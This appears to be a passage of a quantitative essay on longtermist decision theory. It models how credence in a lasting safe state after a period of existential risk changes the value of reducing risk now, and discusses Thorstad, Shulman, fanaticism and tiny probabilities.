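The calculation needs a value for **r, the risk per century**. The superforecasters' figure is about 1.3% and the experts' is about 7.6%. Thorstad's 20% can serve as a more pessimistic case.

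**The chance per century of finding a way into safety, s,** can be estimated from the tournament's forecasts. We assume that finding one requires an AI transformation, and guess that half of such transformations would lead to safety. Spreading the forecasts over a full century then gives an s of about 1.8% for superforecasters and 15% for specialists. We can use 2% for the pessimistic case.

**Risk of relapse.** The race formula gives the chance of reaching safety at least once. The next table shows how long civilisation could then expect to last if the safety is permanent, with a residual risk of one in a million, and if civilisation has a 1% chance per century of falling back into danger.

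| Case | r | s | Chance of reaching safety | Expected length if safety is permanent | Expected length with relapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.3% | 1.8% | 58% | 580,000 centuries | 213 centuries |
| Experts | 7.6% | 15% | 65% | 650,000 centuries | 195 centuries |
| High risk, slow progress | 20% | 2% | 7% | 74,000 centuries | 12 centuries |

The superforecasters and experts disagree about r by a factor of nearly six, but their estimates imply similar chances of reaching safety because the experts also expect faster change. The guess that half of transformations lead to safety matters more than that disagreement. If only one in ten did, the experts' s would be 3% and their implied chance of reaching safety would fall from 65% to 27%.

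We can combine the models by giving each a weight. Only the model with permanent safety contributes to p, because a safe state that keeps failing isn't lasting. If we give that model 10% of the weight, p is about 6% on the superforecasters' or the experts' figures, and 0.7% in the pessimistic case. With the experts' figures, civilisation's expected length is about 65,000 centuries (6.5 million years), and nearly all of that comes from the permanent-safety model.

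**The estimate is best reported as a range.** If the weight on permanent safety could reasonably be anything from 1% to 50%, p runs from about 0.07% in the pessimistic case to 32% on the experts' figures, and the expected length runs from about 750 to 320,000 centuries. The central estimate of 6% implies about a 6% chance of lasting a million years, which lies between the 1% and 23% from the reference classes. This is somewhat reassuring, though the reference classes are also a matter of judgement.

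With the experts' figures for r and s, someone who agrees with Shulman that p is above 50% has to be at least 77% confident that safety, once reached, would be permanent. With the same figures, someone who puts p at 1% needs to be only about 1.5% confident.

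## How the credence changes the value of reducing risk now

A person's credence in a lasting safe state affects how much they should think it is worth to prevent a catastrophe this century. Preventing one gives civilisation the rest of the century and whatever would have followed. So the value of cutting this century's risk is the extra chance of surviving the century, multiplied by the total length that a surviving civilisation can expect. If an action removes a fraction f of the risk r, and E′ is the expected length from the next century onwards, the gain in centuries is

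f × r × (1 + E′).

The 1 stands for the present century. People who disagree about the value of reducing risk often roughly agree on f and r but disagree enormously about E′.

### Danger without end

If the risk stays at r for ever, a civilisation that survives this century can expect another (1 − r)/r centuries, so 1 + E′ = 1/r. The gain is then f × r × 1/r, or f centuries. This is the first result in *High risk, low reward*, and it holds at every level of risk. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more danger, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly.

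Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century. Thorstad considers an action that removes one trillionth of the risk. With eight billion people alive, a trillionth of a century of human life is about ten months of one person's life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

The pessimist's case is even weaker if we compare cuts of equal size in percentage points, which might be fairer since going from 20% to 10% may be much harder than going from 2% to 1%. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05 centuries if the risk starts at 20% and 0.5 centuries if it starts at 2%.

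Longer-lasting effects don't help much either. Permanently cutting a 20% risk per century by a tenth adds five-ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths adds 45 centuries.

### Danger that ends

Now suppose the danger lasts N centuries, counting this one, and then gives way to a safe state. A civilisation rescued this century still has to survive N − 1 dangerous centuries, which it does with probability (1 − r)^(N−1). If V is the expected length of life in the safe state, (1 − q)/q, the gain is

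f[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V.

The first term counts the extra dangerous centuries that civilisation lives through and can't exceed f. The second counts the safe future and can be enormous. The table shows the gain, in centuries, from cutting a 20% risk by a tenth. The first three rows come from Thorstad's table, and the last applies his formula to Shulman's residual risk.

| Residual risk per century | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
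|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 in a million | 16,000 | 2,684 | 288 | 0.5 |

The text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160 centuries for N = 2 and a residual risk of 0.1%. This is a mistake, because the paper's formula and table both give 16, and 160 is the figure for a residual risk of 0.01%. The mistake does not affect Thorstad's argument that the value of reducing risk now is high only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

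He illustrates this with two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should work hard to survive. The second has less than one chance in 10^35 of surviving the year, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad concludes that pessimism about risk tends to lower the value of reducing it. In this model the effect depends on N, because a higher r raises the value by making this century more dangerous and lowers it by making later centuries more dangerous. The second term is largest when r equals 1/N. With a residual risk of 0.01% and two dangerous centuries, raising r from 2% to 20% increases the value of the cut from about 20 centuries to 160. With fifty dangerous centuries, the same change reduces it from 7.5 centuries to 0.1. A high present risk therefore strengthens the case for acting if the danger will soon pass,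 but greatly weakens it if the danger will last for millennia.

### Not knowing how long the danger lasts

Nobody knows N. Suppose that the residual risk is 0.01% and that N is equally likely to be 2 or 50. The cut is worth 160 centuries if N is 2 and 0.1 centuries if N is 50, so its expected value is about 80 centuries. Using the average N of 26 in the formula instead gives 0.9 centuries, which is about ninety times too low.

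As with Weitzman's discount factors, we need to average the results, not the inputs. At 20% risk, each extra dangerous century reduces the value of the safe future by a fifth, so the short cases contribute nearly all of the average. An even chance of 2 or 50 dangerous centuries is worth about as much as a certainty of 5. Even a 1% chance that N is 2, with 99% on 50, makes the cut in risk worth 1.7 centuries, about 16 times as much as if 50 were certain.

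The person in Thorstad's example who doesn't know whether the danger will last a weekend or a year should act much as if it will last a weekend, because precautions could make a real difference if it lasts a weekend but almost none if it lasts a year.

### From credence to value

We write p for the probability that civilisation ever reaches safety. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving this century from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of 2.5%. If the action changes nothing else, civilisation also becomes 2.5% more likely to reach each later century, so its expected length and p both rise by 2.5%. If p was 50%, for example, it becomes 51.25%.

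The next table assumes a residual risk of one in a million per century, and four centuries of expected life without a safe state.

| Credence in the safe state | Expected length (centuries) | Value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth (centuries) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 104 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 10,004 | 250 |
| 10% | 100,004 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 500,002 | 12,500 |
| 51% | 510,002 | 12,750 |

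Raising the credence from 0% to 1% multiplies the value of reducing risk now by about 2,500, while raising it from 50% to 51% increases that value by only 2%. Both steps add 250 centuries, but the first starts from a value close to zero.

Shulman and a sceptic who gives a 1% chance to a lasting safe state therefore differ by a factor of fifty on the value of reducing risk now. That difference could matter if another use of the money were nearly as good. But the sceptic's figure is proportionally much closer to Shulman's than to the one Thorstad gets by assuming constant risk. To stay within a factor of two of Thorstad's figure, a person needs a credence below about 1 in 250,000.

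When the residual risk is higher, the first percentage point of credence adds much less value. At a residual risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, the cut is worth 0.1 centuries with no credence in a safe state, 0.35 at a credence of 1%, and about 12.5 at 50%. Someone who thinks even the best attainable state would be that dangerous can accept Shulman's credence and still find that reducing risk now has fairly modest value.

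### Surviving now or making safety likelier

Some actions make a lasting safe state more likely without changing this century's risk. Working out how rivals could verify a treaty between their AI systems might be one example. At a residual risk of one in a million, raising p by 0.01 of a percentage point is worth about 100 centuries, whatever p was before.

For someone whose p is 50%, that is worth less than 1% as much as cutting this century's risk by a tenth. At a p of 1% it is worth 40% as much, and at 0.01% nearly forty times as much. Doubters therefore seem to have more reason than optimists to work on what happens after civilisation survives.

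This comparison is a little unfair, however, because adding 0.01 of a percentage point barely changes a credence of 50% but doubles one of 0.01%. A doubter may also think that p is very hard to raise. The race model allows a more even comparison, between cutting this century's risk by a tenth and raising s, this century's chance of finding a way into safety, by a tenth. When the safe future supplies nearly all the value, the increase in s is worth 1 − r times as much as the cut in risk. At 20% risk, that is four-fifths, however large or small s is:

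- If s is 1%, cutting the risk is worth about 960 centuries and raising s about 770.
- If s is 20%, the figures are about 11,100 and 8,900.

Neither kind of work is much better in principle. The choice depends mainly on which of the two numbers people can change more cheaply.

Lowering the residual risk would be even more valuable. Cutting that risk by a tenth would make the safe future a ninth longer, which adds about 11% to expected length instead of 2.5%. But the reduction would have to last as long as the safe state. People today could achieve this only by shaping something that durable, such as the rules a million-year institution would enforce.

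### Rescues that only postpone the end

These figures assume that a civilisation saved by some action has the same prospects as any other that survives the century. That may overstate its prospects. A new treatment for heart attacks mostly saves patients with weak hearts, who have fewer years left than the average survivor. Similarly, a civilisation that survives only because of one extra precaution may be unusually reckless and perish soon afterwards. Reducing risk now might then make a slightly longer future more likely but hardly change the chance of a very long one.

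To correct for this, we need u, the chance that a *rescued* civilisation goes on to reach safety. The gain from the safe future is then

f × r × u/q.

With r at 20% and p at 50%, the average civilisation that survives this century has a 62.5% chance of reaching safety. If civilisations that survive only because the risk was cut do equally well, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth the 12,500 centuries in the table. If their chance is only 6%, the cut is worth about 1,200 centuries, and if it is 0.1%, about 20. If they have no chance of reaching safety, the cut is worth only the few extra centuries before they end.

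The right value of u depends on the hazard. Stopping one terrorist group from releasing a pathogen does little to stop the next group, so civilisation might soon need rescuing again. The value of u may be higher for a danger that arises only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that if a benign superintelligent AI came to power without rivals, it might neutralise the other existential risks. Civilisations rescued during the arrival of such an AI could then have better prospects than the average survivor, which would put u above 62.5%.

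Putting u near zero while keeping p at 50% would require a special reason. Many narrow escapes depend on luck, and a civilisation that needed a precaution isn't necessarily much more reckless than one that happened not to need it. The correction could easily reduce the value tenfold, but a ten-thousandfold reduction would require nearly every rescued civilisation to be doomed even though most other survivors reach safety.

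### If later centuries are worth more

So far every century has counted the same, but later centuries might hold more people or better lives. *High risk, low reward* also considers a value per century that grows in proportion to time, to its square or to its cube, while the risk stays constant. Cubic growth fits a civilisation that spreads outwards at a steady speed, because the volume of space it occupies grows with the cube of time. With f × r multiplied by the value that a survivor can expect, a relative cut of f is worth

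- f/r with linear growth,
- f(2 − r)/r² with quadratic growth, and
- f(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ with cubic growth.

The table shows what a one-tenth cut is worth, in centuries as valuable as the present one.

| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

If the value of each century grows over time, this raises the value of reducing risk now far more for optimists about risk than for pessimists, because a civilisation facing 20% risk per century rarely survives to the most valuable centuries.

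A participant in the forum discussion of Thorstad's first version thought these curves were the wrong shape. They suggested that a civilisation able to settle space might expand extremely fast and then run out of room, and that the present century might be worth less than a billionth of what later ones could be. Suppose the value of a century jumped a billionfold next century and risk stayed at 20% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 80 million present centuries, even if civilisation never reached a safe state. A very large, early increase in value can therefore make reducing risk now as valuable as a long future would. Thorstad replied that such a model would be interesting to study, and invited the participant to write one.

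Thorstad (2023) expects that the population may shrink instead. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and only another 20 to 30 billion people are ever born. This is a serious objection to estimating the number of future people by multiplying the length of a long future by today's population. But a population that shrinks for ever eventually disappears, so permanently low birth rates would also rule out a long future. A lasting safe state has to include either a recovery in births or artificial minds that count as successors.

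### Twenty combinations of risk and growth

In 2023 Muñoz Morán, working with the research organisation Rethink Priorities, combined four paths of risk with five paths of value in a model. Its unit of time is a year, so it can handle actions whose effects last less than a century. In one of the paths, value grows logistically, fast at first and then levelling off at a ceiling, much as the forum participant had proposed.

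The next table gives the value of cutting the risk by 0.01% of its level for five years. The unit is one year of the world as it is now.

| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One dangerous period | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
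| Falling exponentially to a low level | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

If value never grows, the action is about 18 times as valuable with one dangerous period as with constant risk. With cubic growth, it is about 160,000 times as valuable. A second dangerous period reduces the action's value by less than a fifth, which fits the earlier finding that a limited number of relapses does limited damage.

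These results also need to be averaged. If someone gives only 1% credence to the combination of one dangerous period and cubic growth, that combination adds at least 546 years to the action's expected value. This is more than the action would be worth under most of the other combinations, even if one of those were certain.

Muñoz Morán also varies how long an action's effects last. If risk and value stay constant, extending the effects from one year to 50 makes the action 47 times as valuable, but extending them from 500 years to 2,000 raises its value by less than half, because civilisation is less likely to survive to benefit from the later years. Muñoz Morán doubts that effects usually last more than 50 years, because political and technological change would weaken them and someone else would probably have done something similar anyway.

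The values for one dangerous period are low partly because some risk remains afterwards. In Muñoz Morán's worked example, the risk is 20% over the first century, then falls to 1 in 10,000 per year, or about 1% per century, and the universe ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years is then worth 28.6 years. If the later risk were instead Shulman's one in a million per century and the universe had no end, halving the risk for the same five years would be worth about 450,000 years.

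### Effects that last until something erases them

The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled how long the effects of present actions last. As Thorstad describes the model, Tarsney compares two ways to spend a million dollars. One is certain to provide 10,000 years of healthy life. The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. If humanity survives, it then spreads through space in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star it settles is worth 5% as much as Earth.

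The benefits last until some event wipes out the difference the action made. Extinction would do this, and so would an event that would have brought about the same good outcome if the action had not been taken. Thorstad simplifies the model by considering only extinction. The long-term option then does more good if the annual risk is below 0.0135%, or about 1.34% per century.

He thinks the assumed expansion is much too fast, because settlers would probably fill a new planet before anyone wanted to leave. If that takes 1,000 years and the next star is five light years away, the frontier would advance at 0.5% of the speed of light. The threshold would then fall to about 0.145% per century.

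In this model, the value of distant settlement rises with the cube of the expansion speed and falls with the fourth power of the risk. Expanding twenty times more slowly therefore divides the value by 8,000, and a risk between nine and ten times lower offsets that loss. The fourth power also makes the result very sensitive to how much credence someone gives to a lower risk. When settlement supplies nearly all the value, a tenfold lower risk makes the long-term option 10,000 times as valuable. Someone who thinks the risk is at the threshold, but gives one chance in 10,000 that it is ten times lower, should roughly double their estimate of the option's value.

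### Cumulative risk

Some arguments that reducing risk is very valuable are based on the size of the future instead of these models. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, or about 10^16 lives. Lowering the chance of losing that future by 1 in 100 million would save 100 million lives in expectation.

Thorstad accepts the multiplication but thinks it is misleading. The reduction has to apply to cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the billion years. If the risk is the same in every century, it must be at most about 1.8 in a million for civilisation to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. (Thorstad gives 1.6.) The risk in every century would therefore have to be about 100,000 times lower than a present risk of 20%.

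That conclusion assumes that the risk stays constant. Suppose instead that p is 50% and the residual risk is one in a million. Civilisation then has about one chance in 44,000 of lasting a billion years. Adding 1 in 100 million to that chance only requires raising the chance of surviving this century by about one part in 2,300, which means cutting the risk from 20% to about 19.96%. The reduction is therefore as small as it first looked, provided that a safe state is reasonably likely.

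*Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”*, a reply to Thorstad, makes this its main objection and argues that we should give non-trivial credence to humanity reaching a state of very low risk.

Thorstad also objects that discussions of cumulative risk treat people today as if they could control risk in centuries they can't affect. He is right, and he adds that every generation would have to cooperate. If the target is one in a million per century and our generation runs a risk of one in ten, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to the target. But this calculation exaggerates the damage from one bad century. A single 10% risk reduces the expected future by a tenth, and if civilisation survives, later generations don't have to compensate for it.

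### Background risk

Thorstad also objects to estimates that include only one hazard. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved by spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assumed that this would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, and that without such a catastrophe Earth would have a population of ten billion for a million years. In one of their three models, the biological risk is between 5 and 14 in 100,000 per century. Dividing the $250 billion by the expected years of life saved gives $18 to $50 per year.

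But a civilisation that avoids a pandemic may still be destroyed by something else. Thorstad calculates that if the total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 per year of life. If the spending also reduces biological risk only in this century, rather than in every later one as well, the cost rises to between about $35,000 and $100,000. With the same one-century effect but a total risk of 1%, it is $1,800 to $5,000, still well above the roughly $100 per year of life he estimates for the best global health programmes.

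Both corrections are sound, and leaving out background risk was a mistake. But the much higher costs come from assuming that background risk never falls, and the paper mostly sets aside the time of perils hypothesis.

Even a small credence in a safe state greatly lowers the cost per year of life. If the present risk stays at 20% and the spending works for this century only, a 1% credence in a safe state with ten billion people and a residual risk of one in a million brings the cost down to between $14 and $40, slightly below the original estimate. A credence of between 0.14% and 0.4%, depending on the biological risk, is enough to match the $100 benchmark. If rescued civilisations were only a tenth as likely as other survivors to reach safety, the required credence would be about ten times higher, between 1.4% and 4%.

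## When a small credence should decide what we do

If a credence of 1% can justify spending on biosecurity, a much smaller one might too, provided the safe future is long enough. But at some point the credence becomes so small that this reasoning seems like a trick.

Three hypothetical people have different credences in a lasting safe state. An optimist gives it 50%, a doubter 1%, and a disbeliever one in a million. They agree on everything else, including a residual risk of one in a million per century.

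Each has $1 billion to spend. The money could buy mosquito nets, which would save 250,000 lives for certain at the rate used in *Summary*, a forum digest of a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen. Or it could fund a project that makes a lasting safe state a tenth more likely and does nothing else. The optimist's 50% would become 55%, and the disbeliever's one in a million would become 1.1 in a million. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives 80 years, a million safe centuries would hold about 12.5 quadrillion lives.

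| Credence in the safe state | Chance that the project makes the difference | Expected lives from the project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 20 | 625 trillion |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 12.5 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1.25 billion |

If they go by expected value, all three should fund the project. The optimist would be acting on ordinary odds. The doubter would be acting on long odds, but people buy insurance against losses less likely than 1 in 1,000. But by funding it, the disbeliever would let 250,000 people die for a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing.

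Philosophers call this fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the view that for any sure good, and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that a gamble on it at that probability is better than the sure good. If the disbeliever's credence fell another millionfold, the project would be worth only about 1,250 lives, and the nets would be worth more. But if the safe state lasted a million times as long, the project would again be worth more than the nets. Someone who argues this way can make up for any drop in credence, as long as it stays above zero, by imagining a longer future.

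The same reasoning applies to disasters. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) includes in its definition of fanaticism the claim that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse. A disbeliever who reasons this way could also let a tiny chance of everlasting tyranny determine what they do.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that people who care about the far future needn't appeal to tiny probabilities. This is true for the optimist and, in this example, for the doubter. Daniel made a similar distinction in his reply to AGB. He accepted a "wager for long futures", because people can have much more impact if the future is long, but thought it unproblematic only if the probability of a long future isn't vanishingly small.

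### Rounding tiny chances down to zero

The philosopher Bradley Monton holds that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, an idea that Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. The threshold for "very small" is hard to set. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day, and the mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton thinks the threshold is subjective within reason. His own is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, less than the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row.

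Under Buffon's threshold or Condorcet's, the disbeliever should buy nets, while the optimist and the doubter should still fund the project. Under Monton's, even the disbeliever should fund the project, so someone can accept his rule and still stake 250,000 lives on a 1 in 10 million chance.

Monton defends the rule by pointing out that we live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a very long run of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect a 1 in 10 million chance to succeed. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, so even extreme long shots will succeed for some of them. This answer is weak when the goal is a lasting safe state. Long shots average out only if they succeed or fail independently, but civilisation has just one future, and if no lasting safe state is possible, every project that aims at one will fail.

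A second problem is that the result depends on what we count as one outcome. If "safety begins at noon on a particular day" is an outcome, even the optimist's 50% splits into pieces that are each far below 1 in 10,000. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, offer a fix they call tail discounting, which ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. With slices of 1 in 10,000, tail discounting removes about 0.2% of the expected length of the safe future for the optimist, about 6% for the doubter, and all of it for the disbeliever.

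Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that rounding down doesn't undermine concern for the far future. On her figures, giving to AI safety saves more lives than giving to nets if humanity can expect to last at least 265 more years. Even with a constant risk of 20% per century, it can expect to last about 400. A disbeliever who ignores the safe state may therefore still have good reason to reduce this century's risk. But Kosonen's argument can't justify the project in the example, because all of its benefit lies in the safe state.

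### What it costs to refuse the long shot

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%. Then he offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each swap looks worth taking, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

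The person can avoid this by refusing some swap, and so turning down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or by denying that if B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C must be better than A. Beckstead and Thomas call anyone who refuses a swap like this timid, and anyone who takes them all reckless. The same kind of swap, repeated about 13,000 times with a 0.1% cut each time, leads from the optimist's credence of 50% to the disbeliever's one in a million. If a tenfold longer future makes up for each cut, the disbeliever's gamble ends up better than the optimist's.

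Timidity also makes tiny differences in probability matter a great deal. Under Buffon's threshold, a 1.01 in 10,000 chance of saving one life beats a 0.99 in 10,000 chance of a million good centuries. Wilkinson thinks this sensitivity is more absurd than fanaticism. It is also impractical here, since nobody can estimate the chance of a safe state to within 2%.

Wilkinson adds that intuitions about small chances are unreliable. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. This result should worry a doubter inclined to treat 1% as zero. It gives less support to betting on a chance of one in 10 million, because showing that people neglect 1% risks doesn't show that they are wrong to neglect risks 100,000 times smaller.

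Recklessness also has serious drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. On this view, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a civilisation that never ends would be better than a guaranteed billion good years.

### A limit on value

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to hold that there is a limit to how good any future can be. Suppose that no future, however long, can be worth more than 100 billion good lives, about the number of humans born so far. The project is then worth 5 billion lives to the optimist, 100 million to the doubter and 10,000 to the disbeliever, who should now buy nets.

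| Rule | 50% | 1% | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value without limit | project | project | project |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 | project | project | nets |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 2 quadrillion | project | project | project |
| Cap value at 100 billion lives | project | project | nets |

The rules lead to different choices only for someone who thinks a lasting safe state is unlikely. Shulman addresses someone whose credence in such a state is above 50%, so the argument doesn't need a solution to the puzzle about fanaticism.

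A cap has odd effects of its own. With this one, the disbeliever would choose a 1 in 10 million chance of saving 100 million lives over saving one life for certain. If we multiply both numbers of lives by 250,000, the preference reverses, although the odds and the ratio between the numbers stay the same. Wilkinson thinks a theory of moral value should not have this implication.

If the cap applies to all the good in the universe, the value of a long future also depends on how much good already exists elsewhere. The disbeliever might then need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding about the nets. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical that badness has a limit, since further years of misery don't seem to matter less and less. Someone who capped the value of good futures but not the harm of bad ones would give enormous weight to a small chance of permanent tyranny.

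### One donor among many

The optimist thinks a safe state is as likely as not, but may still have only a tiny chance of making a difference. If 100,000 donors each give $10,000 to a project with a 1 in 20 chance of success, the chance that any one gift decides the outcome is about 1 in 2 million. Under Buffon's threshold, every donor should buy nets instead, so the project gets no money.

In Kosonen's reply, as *Summary* describes it, an asteroid is heading for Earth. People have many defences, each cheap and very unlikely to work, but launching enough of them would almost certainly stop the asteroid. If everyone ignores small chances, nobody launches anything. She concludes that, plausibly, people should consider what the whole group can achieve.

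A commenter on the digest objects that a utilitarian has no reason to care about the group's chances, because utilitarians compare the options they have, and "everyone launches" isn't one of them. The objection is good, but it counts more against the threshold than against the donation. Someone who maximises expected value never needs to consider the group's chances, because a hundred-thousandth of the project's benefit is still far more than 2.5 lives. With a cap on value, the best choice for one donor is the same as for all of them together, since both sides of the comparison shrink in proportion.

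The optimist's chance is also small for a different reason than the disbeliever's. One optimistic donor has a small chance because 100,000 people share the work, and together they have a 5% chance of success. If 100,000 disbelievers pooled their money, they would still have only 1 chance in 10 million.

### When the credence is a range

So far we have assumed that each person has an exact credence. The earlier worked estimate of p ran from about 0.07% to 32%, and it may be more honest to keep that range than to choose a number inside it. We can then ask whether the decision changes within the range.

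With no cap or threshold, the project beats the nets whenever p is above 1 in 5 billion. With a cap of 100 billion lives, it does so whenever p is above 1 in 40,000. Both figures are well below 0.07%, so people don't need to settle on one credence before they choose. Under Buffon's threshold, the choice does depend on the credence. At the bottom of the range, the project has a 1 in 14,000 chance of making the difference, which is small enough to ignore, but once p reaches 0.1% the chance is large enough to count.

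Rules for choosing with imprecise probabilities matter most in cases like the last one. Under a cautious rule, one option is better only if it does better at every credence in the range, so the project and the nets would be unranked. Under another rule, we choose the option with the best worst case, which would be the nets. Wilkinson notes that when very small differences in probability decide a ranking, people with imprecise probabilities will often be indifferent or have no ranking at all.

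The range for p should start above zero. A lasting safe state may be impossible, but p already includes that doubt. Starting at zero would mean treating certainty of failure as a reasonable opinion, and the worst-case rule would then choose nets however promising the evidence was.

### Whether a longer future would be better

All of this assumes that the lives in a long future would be good. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, questions that assumption. In what it calls the strong form of cluelessness, we know nothing about whether the world will be good or bad overall thousands or millions of years from now. For every utopia there is then an equally plausible dystopia, so the expected value of the long future is zero. In that case, we should buy bed nets however likely we think lasting safety is.

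The main evidence is the poor record of long-range forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts fell towards chance for events about five years ahead. Another argument in the preprint is that even if most human lives are worth living, the future may contain vast numbers of animals and digital minds whose lives are not.

A weaker form of cluelessness allows good futures to be somewhat more likely than bad ones. The preprint applies this to the $250 billion biosecurity programme that Millett and Snyder-Beattie studied. It reports that a 50.1% chance of a good future is enough to bring four of their six cost estimates below the $100 benchmark for global health. That figure looks much too low. If a bad year of life cancels a good one, a 50.1% chance leaves a net gain of at most 0.2% of the future life-years. Those four estimates need about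 31%, so the chance of a good future would have to be at least 66%. The $1 billion project needs a smaller advantage for good futures, and even the disbeliever would need only about a 50.01% chance.

The strong form has a deeper problem, because exactly 50% is a very precise credence for someone who is ignorant. Bad forecasting seems a better reason to use a range than a single number. If the chance that a long future is good lies somewhere between 40% and 60%, the optimist's project could be worth anything from minus 125 trillion lives to plus 125 trillion. Under the cautious rule, we then can't rank it against the nets, and more confidence in reaching a safe state only pushes both extremes further from zero.

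Greaves and MacAskill had already replied to this kind of doubt. In some of the futures they consider, advanced AI locks in a lasting civilisation whatever we do, so people can work on making it better instead of making it more likely to exist. That work would be worthwhile even if the average long future were bad. The preprint calls the reply reasonable, but suggests that such improvements are probably harder to achieve than survival. If so, the argument would rely more heavily on tiny probabilities.

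### A three-part test

Anyone whose decision depends on a long safe future can check it with three changes:

- Divide the credence in the safe state by ten.
- Multiply the residual risk by ten.
- Cap how long civilisation can last, for example at 10,000 years, about as long as it has existed so far.

The table shows the expected lives from the $1 billion project after each change. The number to beat is 250,000.

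| Change | 50% | 1% | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 625 trillion | 12.5 trillion | 1.25 billion |
| A tenth of the credence | 62.5 trillion | 1.25 trillion | 125 million |
| Ten times the residual risk | 62.5 trillion | 1.25 trillion | 125 million |
| Cap of 10,000 years | 62.5 billion | 1.25 billion | 125,000 |
| All three | 6.25 billion | 125 million | 12,500 |

The optimist and the doubter pass every time. The disbeliever passes until the cap applies, then fails because the case for the project depended on a future so long that no one has good evidence about it.

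Someone with a high credence can still fail the test. Spending $1 billion to make a safe state a tenth more likely would be excellent value. If the same money made it only a millionth more likely, the optimist would still pass under each change separately, but would fail under all three together, because the spending would save 62,500 lives in expectation, compared with 250,000 for the nets.
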